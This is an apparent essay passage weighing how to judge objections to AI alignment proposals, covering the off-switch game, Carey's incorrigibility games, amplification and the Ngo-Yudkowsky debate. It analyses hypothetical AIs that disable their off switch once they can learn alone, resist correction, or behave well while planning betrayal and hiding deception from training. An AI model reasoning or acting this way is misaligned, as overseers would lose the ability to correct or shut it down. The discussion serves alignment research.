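Kelly was mainly concerned with radical scepticism, such as the claim that we know nothing about the world outside our minds. Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), extends the defence to disputed questions in politics, religion and science. Fantl calls a counterargument "apparently flawless" to someone who has spent significant time on it, finds each step compelling and can't expose a flaw. Everyone should agree that knowledge can survive some such arguments. A trick proof that 1 = 0 doesn't make anyone doubt arithmetic, and a conjuror's audience doesn't conclude that a rabbit has appeared from nothing in an empty hat. Fantl argues that knowledge can survive in disputed cases too, because failing to find a flaw is often rather weak evidence that there isn't one.

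Finding no flaw in an argument is weaker evidence that it is sound when the person looking is worse at spotting flaws. Suppose an amateur would find no flaw in 95% of the sound arguments in a technical field and 90% of the misleading ones. When the amateur finds no flaw in an argument, the odds that it is sound rise by only about 6%. If an expert would also pass 95% of the sound arguments but only 20% of the misleading ones, the odds rise almost fivefold when the expert finds no flaw. Fantl concludes that being an amateur can help people keep their knowledge, as long as that knowledge rests on something they can judge. His examples include atheists who cannot answer the argument that the universe is finely tuned for life, and people who disbelieve in psychic phenomena but cannot fault the statistical studies that report them.

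This means that the more Anna knows about training AI with human reviewers, the more her colleagues should respect her first reaction to the confession rule. But her knowledge also makes it count more against that reaction if she studies the rule for a month and finds no flaw, whereas a newcomer who found none would have learned very little. Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to keep one's knowledge while dismissing counterarguments. Amateurs may also misjudge how good their own grounds are.

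On Fantl's definition, being open-minded about an argument requires being willing to lower your confidence if you study it and can't find the flaw. He concludes that you shouldn't be open-minded about an argument you know is misleading. Often you shouldn't discuss it with a closed mind either, because you would have to be insincere, disrespectful or ineffective. He allows exceptions, such as correcting an easily corrected error. Applied to the confession rule, this would let Anna refuse to read the proposal if she already knew it was wrong. But she would then have given up her best chance of finding what Chen found, and if she only thought she knew, she would have no way to find that out.

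### Does this protect any dogma?

The main objection to Moore's reversal is that anyone can use it. A cult member can say that the leader is never wrong, so the evidence against the leader must be faulty somewhere. The director of Anna's company can say that the confession rule is safe, so Chen's argument about the six breaches and the ten must contain a mistake. Arthur Eddington rejected Chandrasekhar's theory this way because it implied that stars could collapse.

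Jason Marsh (2017) argues that neither believers nor secular critics should reject arguments in the philosophy of religion without finding their flaws until someone justifies the practice better. Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, disputes the idea behind the practice, that common sense is more plausible than the philosophical claims that conflict with it. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, argues that Kelly's critique of scepticism fails. Kelly himself concedes that it is hard to see how the position differs from plain dogmatism.

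A defender of Moore can reply that the reversal works only for people who know that the conclusion is false. The cult member's logic is fine, but the leader is sometimes wrong, so the cult member never had that knowledge. This is true, but it doesn't help people tell whether they themselves are in Moore's position or the cult member's. Both feel certain, and Kahneman and Klein found that a feeling of certainty is poor evidence.

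Another reply limits what the reversal protects. In the version Kelly explores, no philosophical argument can overturn a Moorean fact, but an experience or a scientific discovery might. The reversal therefore doesn't protect Eddington's view once astronomers have found black holes. Fantl also accepts that a good enough counterargument sometimes destroys knowledge, so nobody can decide once and for all to ignore future counterarguments.

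These replies justify Moore's confidence but give Anna little support. Everyone has seen things move throughout their waking life, and nobody has nearly as much evidence that an untried plan will fail. Anna can still decline to believe that the plan is safe, which requires much less than knowing that it is unsafe. To say as confidently as Moore that the plan must contain an error, she would need to show that it conflicts with something as certain as the fact that things move.

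### The drive with the secret spreadsheet

In *Cat-Belling Problems*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), one of the first people to work on AI safety, describes a case where an objector does have something that secure. He recalls a man he calls Mr. L, who told an internet mailing list in the 1990s about a new spaceship drive. A rocket moves forward by throwing exhaust backward. Mr. L said his drive would push a ship forward without throwing anything out, which would violate conservation of momentum. His animation showed small masses circling inside a drum. They sped up at the top and slowed down at the bottom, so they went round one side faster than the other and pressed harder on that wall.

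An example with invented figures shows what Mr. L had left out. A 1 kg ball crosses the top of the drum moving right, and the machinery speeds it up from 1 to 3 metres per second. The right-hand wall turns it round, and it crosses the bottom moving left. There the machinery slows it to 1 metre per second, and the left-hand wall turns it back. In units of kilogram-metres per second, the ball pushes the right-hand wall to the right by 6 and the left-hand wall to the left by 2. Mr. L would count the difference of 4 as thrust. But the ball also pushes the machinery to the left, by 2 when it is sped up at the top and by another 2 when it is slowed at the bottom. The total is 6 − 2 − 2 − 2 = 0.

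When Mr. L was told of the problem, he answered that of course he knew, and that he had designed complicated "compensators" to stop the forces from cancelling. He had a spreadsheet that showed a net thrust, but he would not let anyone see it because the compensators were his trade secret.

Yudkowsky asks how anybody can be sure that a spreadsheet they have never seen is wrong. In known physics, every interaction conserves momentum. The ball gains whatever momentum the ship loses, so each push adds zero to their total momentum. "An arithmetic series all of whose terms are 0 will sum to ..." he writes, and it makes no difference how many compensators there are or how cleverly Mr. L arranges them. A clever machine might be the first exception if conservation of momentum were only a pattern in past observations, like the rule that all swans are white. But a spreadsheet that uses known physics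 and shows thrust must contain a bookkeeping error. This reasoning would not have applied if Mr. L had instead claimed to have found new physics and offered to show a prototype hovering, and the only way to check his claim would have been to look at the prototype.

This is Moore's reversal with a much better starting point, because the critic knows why the conclusion is false and what sort of mistake to look for, though not which cell of the spreadsheet contains it.

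### Why complications hide mistakes

Yudkowsky guesses that Mr. L had seen the flaw himself and couldn't bear to give up, so he added compensators until the design was too complicated for him to see why it failed. He compares this to the optimizer's curse. If you choose the best-looking of many options, you will tend to choose one that you have overrated. Suppose none of Mr. L's designs can work, but each time he tries one he has a 5% chance of making an unnoticed error that makes it appear to work. If he stops at the first design that appears to work, the chance that he finds one within fifty tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. More complicated designs leave more room for error, so the effect gets worse as he goes on.

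Honest people can also end up hiding a flaw in an alignment proposal. When critics find a fault, the proposal's makers revise it, which either repairs the fault or moves it somewhere harder to see, and the critics are satisfied in both cases.

The hard part of a plan can also be in the section that nobody has built yet. Yudkowsky quotes a 1997 email in which Carl Feynman recalls how, as a boy, he and his father, the physicist Richard Feynman, examined the plans for an engine that would run on heat from the air. The inventors had built half of it, which worked as far as they could test it. Eventually the Feynmans found that the other half included a component that would take in warm refrigerant and cool air and give out hot refrigerant and cold air, but heat does not flow from a cooler substance to a warmer one on its own. Yudkowsky thinks that developers make the same mistake when they plan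 to build more capable AI first and then have it work out how to align AI. They can easily check whether the AI is becoming more capable, but he knows of no published proposal for checking whether its answers about alignment are honest or correct.

He does not accept every reason for dismissing Mr. L. The fact that Mr. L named the drive after himself is weak evidence against it, because an inventor with a working drive in the 1990s could easily have done the same. Scott Aaronson's complaint about papers not typeset in TeX is better founded, if his estimates are right.

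### Who will bell the cat?

The essay takes its title from a fable in which some mice decide to hang a bell on the cat so they can hear it coming. Everyone is delighted until an old mouse asks who will put it on. In Yudkowsky's continuation, the old mouse explains that fastening the collar would take about five seconds, and that the cat kills any mouse that comes near it in half a second. The young mouse proposes a bell that rings even upside down, a coat of glow-in-the-dark paint, and a meeting to choose the right mouse for the job, but none of these would give a mouse enough time to fasten the collar. The old mouse goes off to think about whether the cat ever sleeps, since that might.

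Yudkowsky concludes that anyone with a plan for a notoriously hard problem should, before describing the plan, explain how it gets past the central difficulty in the simplest case they can find. Mr. L needed to show only one interaction that did not add zero. If he started with the wheels and gears instead, his listeners could infer that he had not understood why experts thought the drive impossible, and could reasonably stop listening. Yudkowsky allows that the explanation may be somewhat more complicated than the difficulty.

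He also warns that people can misuse this demand by insisting on too simple an argument. He imagines the prosecution at the Scopes trial of 1925, in which a Tennessee teacher faced charges for teaching evolution, demanding to know when a monkey gave birth to a non-monkey. No such birth occurred. Evolution adds up many small changes, and a biologist who tried to explain this would sound evasive to a prosecutor who wanted one decisive step. Unlike the steps in Mr. L's drive, which contribute zero and so add up to nothing, these changes are small but not zero, and a million of them can turn one species into another. A critic therefore needs a reason to think that the ordinary steps contribute nothing before demanding the decisive one.

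Yudkowsky complains in a footnote that people have also misused the point about complexity. He says many donors who preferred to buy mosquito nets were sure that any more complicated plan for helping humanity, including work on the dangers of AI, must contain a fatal error somewhere.

### Who may ask which step breaks the rule?

One reader of the essay proposed a stricter test. If you can name an invariant, meaning something that no permitted step can change, you are entitled to ask which step of the plan changes it. Without one, you aren't entitled to ask for a particular step. In the reader's first example, Alice has a fourteen-step proof of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, and Bob asks which step overcomes the essential difficulty. Alice can fairly answer that every step is elementary and that together they work. In the second, she claims to have proved that P≠NP, and Bob can ask at which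 step the proof "fails to relativize". Many methods of proof would work just as well if every computer could consult a magic device that instantly answers certain hard questions, and with some such devices P and NP are known to be equal. A correct proof that they differ must therefore contain a step that breaks down when one of those devices is present, and Alice ought to be able to point to it.

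Yudkowsky thought this test too narrow. The second law of thermodynamics, which says that the total disorder of a closed system never falls, is not a conservation law, since disorder can rise, but it still makes sense to ask an inventor where in the machine disorder falls. He suggested a more general form, in which a critic names constraints on each step and shows that no plan can reach its goal while every step obeys them. Another reader objected that the test might exclude nothing. If "there is no bell on the cat" counts as an invariant, as the first reader had suggested, then so does "this problem is still unsolved", which a critic could use against any plan.

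The fable shows how an apparent invariant can mislead. The rule that the cat kills any mouse within half a second only summarizes some unhappy experiences and doesn't cover traps. Readers suggested using a device to fit the collar with no mouse present, or persuading the cat's owners to fit it. In one reader's ending, a woman finds the young mouse's collar in a cupboard, thinks it charming and puts it on the cat. The part that mattered there was the work on the bell, which had looked like a distraction.

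Even the argument from momentum has an exception. Readers pointed to the physicist Jack Wisdom, who calculated that a body in curved space could move itself by repeatedly changing shape, without throwing anything out. The usual proof that a closed machine can't do this assumes that space is flat. The effect is far too small to save Mr. L's proposal, and physicists can state in one sentence which assumption it breaks, as Yudkowsky would want.

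One reader thought the closest thing to an invariant in alignment was an informal argument about how any system that reliably achieves its goals must behave. The reader found the argument compelling but much less well defined than any law of thermodynamics, and so did not think it should carry the same weight. Yudkowsky, who drafted most of the essay in 2021, had meant to fill this gap by ending it with a list of the cat-belling problems in AI and an explanation of why each one was central. After several attempts at the explanations, he gave up and published the list without them. The essay therefore makes a good case for asking about the central difficulty where one exists, but does not establish what the central difficulties of alignment are.

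A critic may still find an invariant in a particular plan. Under the confession rule, the AI earns nothing for confessing a breach that the reviewers could not have found. That reward stays at zero even if the company adds a longer form, an oath and a monthly summary. Once Chen has explained this to Boris, Boris's general objection becomes much more useful. He can ask which part of any revised version rewards the AI for admitting something that nobody would have found, and the secret recordings are a direct answer to that question.

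### A machine for doing alignment research

Yudkowsky had been comparing alignment proposals to perpetual motion machines for years. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten covered Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue with the OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, explained the comparison as a complaint that when a critic debunks one design, the inventor adds a few more pulleys and carries on.

The most direct challenge to the comparison came in February 2025, in the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*. The post argues that human researchers should build AI agents they can trust to replace them, and leave the alignment of superintelligent AI to those agents. It sets out several strategies and four supporting arguments, with many diagrams. Yudkowsky asked instead for a single simple principle that explains how people could train an AI and be justified in trusting what it tells them about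 alignment, if they can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones. An AI trained on their approval would learn to produce whatever they approve of, including bad arguments. He guessed that a long paper that does not state the key problem and its solution at the start is like a perpetual motion machine too complicated for its inventor to keep track of.

The post's author tried to answer in the form he had asked for. Developers would train an AI to imitate a trusted expert doing three months of work. Copies of it would build and check an imitation of the same expert doing six months of work, and so on up to many decades. Each generation would only have to vouch for a small change. Another commenter objected that some long calculations can't be split among many copies working side by side, and the author conceded that the scheme was mainly an illustration.

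The author thought that the greatest danger was an AI that behaved well while planning to betray its makers later. A third commenter asked what developers would do if they detected such a plan, since training the AI not to show it might only teach the AI to hide it. The commenter compared leaving out this problem to explaining how to build a nuclear reactor without explaining how to keep the uranium under control. The author agreed that preventing such deception was most of what humans needed to solve, and thought that careful experiments could make progress.

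Within a few comments, Yudkowsky's question had reduced a set of diagrams to one open problem that both sides recognised, without anyone needing to appeal to a law of nature.

Another commenter objected to the analogy with thermodynamics. Neural networks are so messy that nobody can prove much about how they will behave, and the commenter argued that this makes it as hard to prove alignment impossible as to prove a system safe. The commenter also said that the laws of thermodynamics had more evidence behind them than any claim that an alignment proposal must fail, "arguably by billions or trillions of bits". One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so even a hundred bits would be overwhelming. The figure is rhetorical, but thermodynamics does have more evidence behind it, because engineers have been testing it for two centuries and nobody has yet tried to align a superintelligent AI.

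Yudkowsky answered that he was asking what the plan was for getting behaviour that people can't verify, not claiming that thermodynamics forbids it. When the critic replied that such plans faced no decisive obstacle, another participant pointed out that Yudkowsky had just denied claiming they did. One commenter explained that the analogy applies only to complicated schemes that fail to address the central difficulty. Physics rules out perpetual motion, but no comparable theory rules out an AI that people can verify to be safe. A nuclear reactor is a better comparison, because building one is hard but possible.

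The clarification answers the criticism, but it also gives up the certainty that made Mr. L's case striking. His listeners knew that the drive was impossible, so they could be sure that a spreadsheet they hadn't seen was wrong. Someone who thinks only that aligning a superintelligent AI is very hard can still ask how a proposal overcomes the difficulty. Yudkowsky asked Geoffrey Irving this in 2026 about debate, the proposal to have AIs argue before a human judge. If the proposer has no short answer, that is a reason to doubt the plan, but nobody knows how strong a reason, because nobody has measured how often people with a sound plan would have a short answer ready.

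## What became of early objections to alignment proposals?

Some objections to alignment proposals are now old enough that we can trace what became of them. None has been settled as clearly as the doubts about OPERA's neutrinos, because nobody has built the superhuman machines that most of these proposals are meant for. But critics have turned several of the objections into precise claims, and AI has since advanced enough for parts of them to be tested.

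### A robot that leaves its off switch alone

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal when it's off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) proposed a way to remove that reason. The paper's robot tries to do whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

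Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance that the plan is worth −10. The owner knows which is true.

| The robot's choice | Plan is good (60%) | Plan is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Asking is best because the owner stops the plan only when it is bad, so the robot expects to do better by 4 if it leaves the switch working. This holds only if the robot treats the owner's decision as information about the plan. If it thought the switch went off at random, asking would never beat the better of the other two choices.

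Real owners make mistakes. If this one chooses wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, which is more than the 2 from acting at once as long as e is below 40%. If the robot becomes 95% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the robot asks only if the owner errs less than 5% of the time. In this example, the robot defers as long as it thinks its owner is less likely to be wrong than it is, and a robot that is certain defers only to an owner who never errs.

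Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this, giving the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also showed that designers can't fix the problem by making the robot much less certain than its evidence warrants, because the robot would then be of little use.

### When the robot has nothing left to learn

The objection to this proposal is, roughly, that a machine will defer to people only while it has something to learn from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues came close to this objection in their own conclusion, where they warned that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

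For example, with the same numbers, asking is worth 5 if the owner errs 10% of the time. But suppose the robot can instead disable the switch, read the owner's old messages until it knows whether the plan is good, and carry out the plan only if it is. Doing so is worth 6, so the robot disables the switch.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, the standard statement of the objection from Yudkowsky's side, adds that the machine can behave this way before it has finished learning. If it can foresee that it will eventually know enough to act alone, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off. Arbital traces the problem to earlier work on a different shutdown scheme. Like the neonatal nurses, the critics therefore seem to have recognised a familiar failure, and they could describe it.

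A robot that has correctly learned what its owner wants helps the owner by ignoring a mistaken command. The danger is that the robot may have learned the wrong thing.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates an objection to assistance games with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People point out that it still doesn't know the colour, so it should let them switch it off. It asks them what the colour is, they tell it, and it has no further reason to listen to them. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, had struggled for a long time to understand the objection, even after others had stated it.

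### Ryan Carey's broken robots

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built small games in which the proposal fails. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine learns what a person wants by watching what the person does.

In Carey's game, the machine can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. The programmers have a 90% chance of describing these rewards correctly. Otherwise they make a sign error, and the machine counts the −50 as 54. A machine with this error takes the risky route whatever the human tells it, even if told to shut down. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, an average of 2.5 per game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever instructions they give. The machine's uncertainty about what the human wants doesn't help,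 because it doesn't extend to the programmers' description of the rewards, which is where the error is.

Carey then tried some repairs:

- If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown command, the human can average 0.9 per game. But if the machine can find a route that avoids the place where the command works, the losses return.
- If they pay the machine a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when nothing is wrong, and the human gets nothing.
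- If they pay it exactly what it would have earned by continuing, the result depends on trifles. The machine accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch costs it slightly, and avoids the switch if it gains slightly, for instance by reusing the switch's parts.

The flaw Carey found is that the 2016 theorem assumes the machine reasons correctly from a correct description of the possible rewards, while people mainly want an off switch for the times when something like that has gone wrong. Carey recommended a small, separately checked shutdown module. Carey did not conclude that the whole approach was hopeless, and suggested that designers could probably describe such a module within the same framework.

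### What Stuart Russell answered

Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game, answered the finished-learning objection in an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten. He thought the critics had simply assumed a machine that was certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had initially given the truth a probability of zero. He added that if the machine's final goal gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would still do far better than they could by themselves.

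Yudkowsky replied that any learning rule anyone knew how to write would converge on something far from what people value. A perfect rule, he said, would produce a machine that was safe to leave in charge but still would not let people correct it. Alexander did not take a side, and concluded that the crux was whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody could correct.

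A later defender of the approach agreed that designers must give the truth some probability at the start, but called this a separate problem from what happens once the AI has finished learning. Another researcher replied that people had wanted corrigibility as a safeguard in case they got the starting assumption wrong, and that uncertainty about human wishes doesn't provide one.

Later theory has mostly spelled out the conditions under which a machine will accept shutdown. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL machine does so if, among other things, the human never asks for it unnecessarily and the machine knows what the human has observed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, uncertainty is necessary for a robot to leave the switch alone but may not be enough. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025)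 extends earlier results on shutdown resistance to a broad class of machines that simply maximise expected reward.

The 2016 theorem is still correct. The larger hope that uncertainty would keep a very capable machine correctable depends on an assumption that both sides can now identify. None of this work tested the idea on a powerful AI, and Alexander noted that nobody knew how to build this kind of uncertainty into systems trained by deep learning. Russell replied that future AI might combine deep learning with methods people can program more directly.

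### Amplification and the missing assumption

Paul Christiano's amplification proposal starts with an AI that imitates a person. Developers give a person many copies of that AI as assistants, train a new AI to imitate the whole team, and repeat. Christiano hoped that each AI would be more capable than the last while keeping the person's good intentions.

In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long criticism of the idea. His overall complaint, which was close to Anna's, was that he could not see "any concrete setup" in which all the parts worked at once. He warned that he might be attacking his own misunderstanding. But Christiano had earlier challenged him to name something such a system could not do, and Yudkowsky had an example.

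Yudkowsky described a relay of workers who know arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and are replaced every evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus. He thought they could do it only by carrying out a computation that none of them understood. Their good intentions would then be useless, because no worker could tell whether the result would do good or harm. Well-meaning parts do not in general combine into a well-meaning whole, so Christiano needed a further assumption, and Yudkowsky did not know what it was.

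Christiano agreed that aligned parts could form a misaligned whole. He thought that particular kinds of optimisation cause misalignment, and he planned to combine weak agents without introducing those kinds. He said that he and his critic could test whether difficult thinking can be divided up in this way by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed.

Yudkowsky's other main challenge was that a program could do its task and also do something hidden. A developer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, since it would add nothing. But Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, a Go program that scholars can't tell from a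 historical master is harder to build than one that beats him. The imitating AI might therefore have to be as dangerous as the AI that the scheme was supposed to make safe.

He also estimated how much human thought one version of the scheme would take. In this version, developers train a million predictors of human behaviour and remove the dishonest ones by comparing them with real people. A dishonest predictor might shift only a millionth of its probability to harmful answers, so each comparison would lower its odds by only about one part in a million. Making the odds against it a thousand to one would take about seven million comparisons, since (1 − 0.000001)^7,000,000 is roughly 1/1,000. For a million predictors, he estimated 14 million comparisons, each requiring a person to think for a day, or about 38,000 years of thought in total.

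Christiano replied that he had mentioned the million predictors only as one possible approach and had since become pessimistic about it. He guessed that a cleverer method would need only a few comparisons per bad predictor. He also agreed that exact imitation was implausible. He was relying instead on having a more capable AI inspect a weaker one's actions for hidden effects, and on finding the situations where an AI would behave badly. He called both problems hard and said a proof that either was impossible would largely convince him that his approach was doomed.

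This exchange made the disagreement much clearer, but its most important terms stayed informal. Neither man had a definition of the kinds of optimisation that cause trouble, a measure of how inexact a safe imitation could be, or a theorem about which kinds of thinking can be divided among many workers. Despite his objection, Yudkowsky recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use for the work.

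### What language models did to the argument

Yudkowsky had called it "a pretty huge ask" for an AI to imitate people well enough to stay both intelligent and good. After OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, a critic argued that this looked too pessimistic. The critic now expected language models to become inexact imitations of people that could do useful work while still broadly agreeing with people about what one ought to do.

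A defender of Yudkowsky's view replied that the difficult thinking was still to come, such as reading a large body of faulty code and fixing a bug that depends on how the whole system behaves. The defender doubted that an AI could do this before it was close to doing the core work of a programmer. Language models now fix bugs like this and do a great deal of programming, so the prediction has not failed. But it was hard to prove wrong, because it did not say how capable a programmer an AI would have to be before it became dangerous. The critic had already complained that the objection was hard to find persuasive if no result short of catastrophe could count against it.

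The progress weakens the claim that useful imitation needs a superintelligence, but it provides little evidence about whether a huge team of imitations would stay trustworthy while doing work that none of its members understood.

### Reasons that defeated their explainer

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of alignment in a long online conversation that their colleagues later published. Ngo suggested that people might build an AI that was far better than humans at proving theorems but had no goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was overestimating how separate these abilities are. He compared them to driving a red car and driving a blue car, because a system trained to be very good at driving the red car would also have the basic ability to drive the blue one.

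When Ngo and Yudkowsky turned to science, Ngo suggested discussing what research at Einstein's level has in common with taking over the world. Yudkowsky replied that he had not had much luck explaining this to anyone, and that some things "defeat my abilities as an explainer." He argued instead that someone who doesn't know what two abilities share will imagine them as more separate than they are, so Ngo could know that his estimate was biased, and in which direction, without knowing the details.

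This argument has some force, because if you expect that learning something would raise your estimate, you should raise it now. Suppose Ngo thinks there is a 20% chance that a superhuman theorem-prover would be dangerous, but would say 80% if he came to share a real insight of Yudkowsky's. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that the insight is real, his estimate should already be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. If he thinks there is only a 10% chance, his estimate should be 26%. The argument's strength therefore depends on how far Ngo trusts an insight that he can't inspect. Anna's colleagues have the same problem with her.

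Ngo also pointed out a bias in the other direction, that people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears, for example, might assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. Since people can be biased in either direction, knowing that someone is ignorant isn't enough to tell which way to correct their estimate.

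Ngo offered to restate Yudkowsky's position, or to compare their predictions about AI capabilities over the next few years. In their second conversation, Yudkowsky said that Ngo would need to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe" to grasp his concept of utility. Ngo described one of his own disagreements as still "inchoate", so both were partly in Anna's position.

Yudkowsky also said that when he debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, he had concentrated on AI that improves its own design and missed that developers might make rapid progress just by using far more computing power. He maintained that his argument about self-improvement was still correct, but that other things had happened first. He accepted that he might be similarly wrong about other matters.

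### Checking 2021 against 2026

Yudkowsky said that his theory of intelligence ruled out "very very little". It allowed for an AI that proved the abc conjecture by combining many shallow patterns with a deep search, and for a superhuman theorem-prover that wasn't an agent. He suspected that making models like GPT-3 larger would not by itself produce a true general intelligence, but he didn't rule it out. He expected that an AI sufficiently superhuman at almost anything would tend to become able to take over the world, though more slowly if its skill was theorem-proving. He also expected the world to spend less than five years with AI at roughly human level before more dangerous AI arrived.

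Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AI looked very difficult. But he thought it plausible that AI could greatly outperform people at mathematics and some science while remaining much less able to pursue goals in the world, and that such AI could help with alignment before anything more dangerous existed.

AI has since improved quickly at mathematics. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction-market page, records that Christiano had put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky had put it above 16%. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for his higher estimate, but the forecast was about the speed of progress and did not test his views on danger. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025)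 adds that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

Much harder results followed, including the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 and the proof of the abc conjecture that Alpöge announced in December. Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky had said that this couldn't happen or that it would by itself be a catastrophe. Yudkowsky had explicitly allowed for such results, which is a problem for anyone who cites them as a refutation of him. They slightly favour Ngo, since Yudkowsky thought there was some chance that an AI this good at mathematics would already be extremely dangerous.

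Ngo and Yudkowsky had discussed an AI trained mainly on mathematics. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said that its winning model was not built for the olympiad and used only general-purpose techniques. Alpöge worked with Claude, which also writes software and answers everyday questions. Developers got great mathematical ability from systems that were already broad, so they have not tested whether a narrow system would have stayed narrow.

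Ngo's view of self-knowledge has held up less well. He thought an AI could plausibly solve scientific problems while barely knowing that it was an AI or that people were training it, and that it was unlikely to learn this by accident. Researchers reported in 2026 that capable models can tell when they are being tested. This does not refute him, because he said only that an AI could lack this knowledge, and developers have done little to keep it from their models. But anyone who relied on models lacking it by default would have been wrong.

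Yudkowsky's suspicion about larger models is hard to judge because developers both enlarged the models and trained them with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and because he had not defined "true AGI". The two had also not agreed on what event would start the five-year period. They disagreed about whether AI could do important alignment research safely, and in May 2026 developers could still reliably test their alignment methods only on models less capable than people.

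### Did machines fail to grasp human values?

An older warning about machines and human values can mean several things. It can mean that a machine might not understand those values, that it might understand them only once it is too powerful for anyone to safely ask it to explain them, or that it might understand them perfectly and not care. Many people remember it as a warning that machines would struggle to grasp what people value, which language models seem to have disproved, since they discuss moral questions sensibly and usually understand what a request is for.

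In 2023, people were asking whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should become more optimistic, since GPT-4 seemed to follow instructions and respect moral limits fairly well. Matthew Barnett addressed the question in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He claimed that people had expected it to be very hard to specify human values in a usable form, and that GPT-4 now came close to doing so. He said he was not accusing MIRI of having believed that AI wouldn't understand human values, and he accepted that an AI which can judge outcomes much as people do may still not care about them.

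MIRI's defenders replied that they had always expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to know what people want, and had worried instead about making it act accordingly. Others addressed Barnett's actual claim, arguing that a more powerful AI needs a more accurate specification. GPT-4's moral judgements might be good enough for ordinary decisions but still lead to disaster if a far more capable AI optimized for them as hard as it could.

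This second reply also applies to Russell's defence of the off-switch game. An error in an AI's goal that loses people 0.1% of the value they could have had is harmless by definition. But a 0.1% change to a written description of human values could lose them much more, for instance if it left out boredom and people spent eternity repeating one pleasant experience. Nobody can tell from GPT-4's answers to everyday questions how large the loss would be.

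Some of Yudkowsky's earlier writing sounds like a prediction about what AIs would understand. He described two plans for rescuing someone's grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection, and asked whether an AI would know that the music mattered. He was discussing whether an AI weak enough to be safe could describe the important effects of its plans. A critic pointed out that GPT-3 could already do that. A defender replied, agreeing about GPT-3 but reading the passage as being about how hard it is to specify exactly what you want. The defender admitted that this reading was "perhaps" unhistorical.

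The evidence has gone against the claim that only a dangerously powerful machine could recognise ordinary human values, and it has weakened the claim that nobody could extract a rough description of those values in time. It has not shown that a very capable AI would act on those values when it could get away with ignoring them.

### Who decides what an objection meant?

Disputes over what an objection originally meant are hard to settle, partly because critics adapt what they say to their audience. When Rohin Shah drafted a newsletter summary of the 2021 debate, he described what he took to be Yudkowsky's main argument for pessimism. In emails the two later published, Yudkowsky asked him not to call it that, because he had chosen those answers for Ngo's questions and would have said different things to somebody else.

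Shah accepted the correction but asked whether this was one of several independent reasons, so that removing it would make almost no difference, or whether refuting it would change Yudkowsky's overall view a great deal. The question was useful because, without an answer, a proponent could spend months refuting an argument and then find the objector just as pessimistic as before. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that removing five reasons for failure doesn't help much if two harder ones remain. That is true, but it also means that an objector who doesn't list the other reasons can keep the same view no matter how many arguments are refuted.

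Yudkowsky had a similar complaint about optimists. He said they describe a helpful AI in such general terms that their idea of it can change with the question. They imagine it giving out complete instructions for microscopic factories when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. He thought their plans would look much worse if they had to describe one particular AI and stick to it.

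Objections can also change meaning. People deciding what to worry about may use "The machine won't grasp our values" to mean that a machine won't understand those values, but once a machine does understand them, the same words may be used to mean that it won't be motivated by them. The objections that fared best included specific details. Carey's specified a sign error and a loss of 50, so anyone could check whether the machine shut down. Yudkowsky's challenge to amplification specified workers who lasted one day and named a piece of mathematics, so Christiano could dispute it without first asking what Yudkowsky meant.

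Ngo asked for advance predictions because he wanted to know whether Yudkowsky's central idea was a sharp concept or only a suggestive metaphor. Yudkowsky could not fully explain the idea, so a surprising correct prediction was the next best evidence. Yudkowsky objected that this was the wrong test for some ideas. People trust probability theory, for example, without expecting it to predict a new planet, as Newton's theory of gravity did. But people can learn probability theory from a textbook and check it themselves. Ngo had no textbook on Yudkowsky's idea and no prediction from it, so he had little to judge it by besides Yudkowsky's record.

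## Can a judge tell a well-founded doubt from an empty one?

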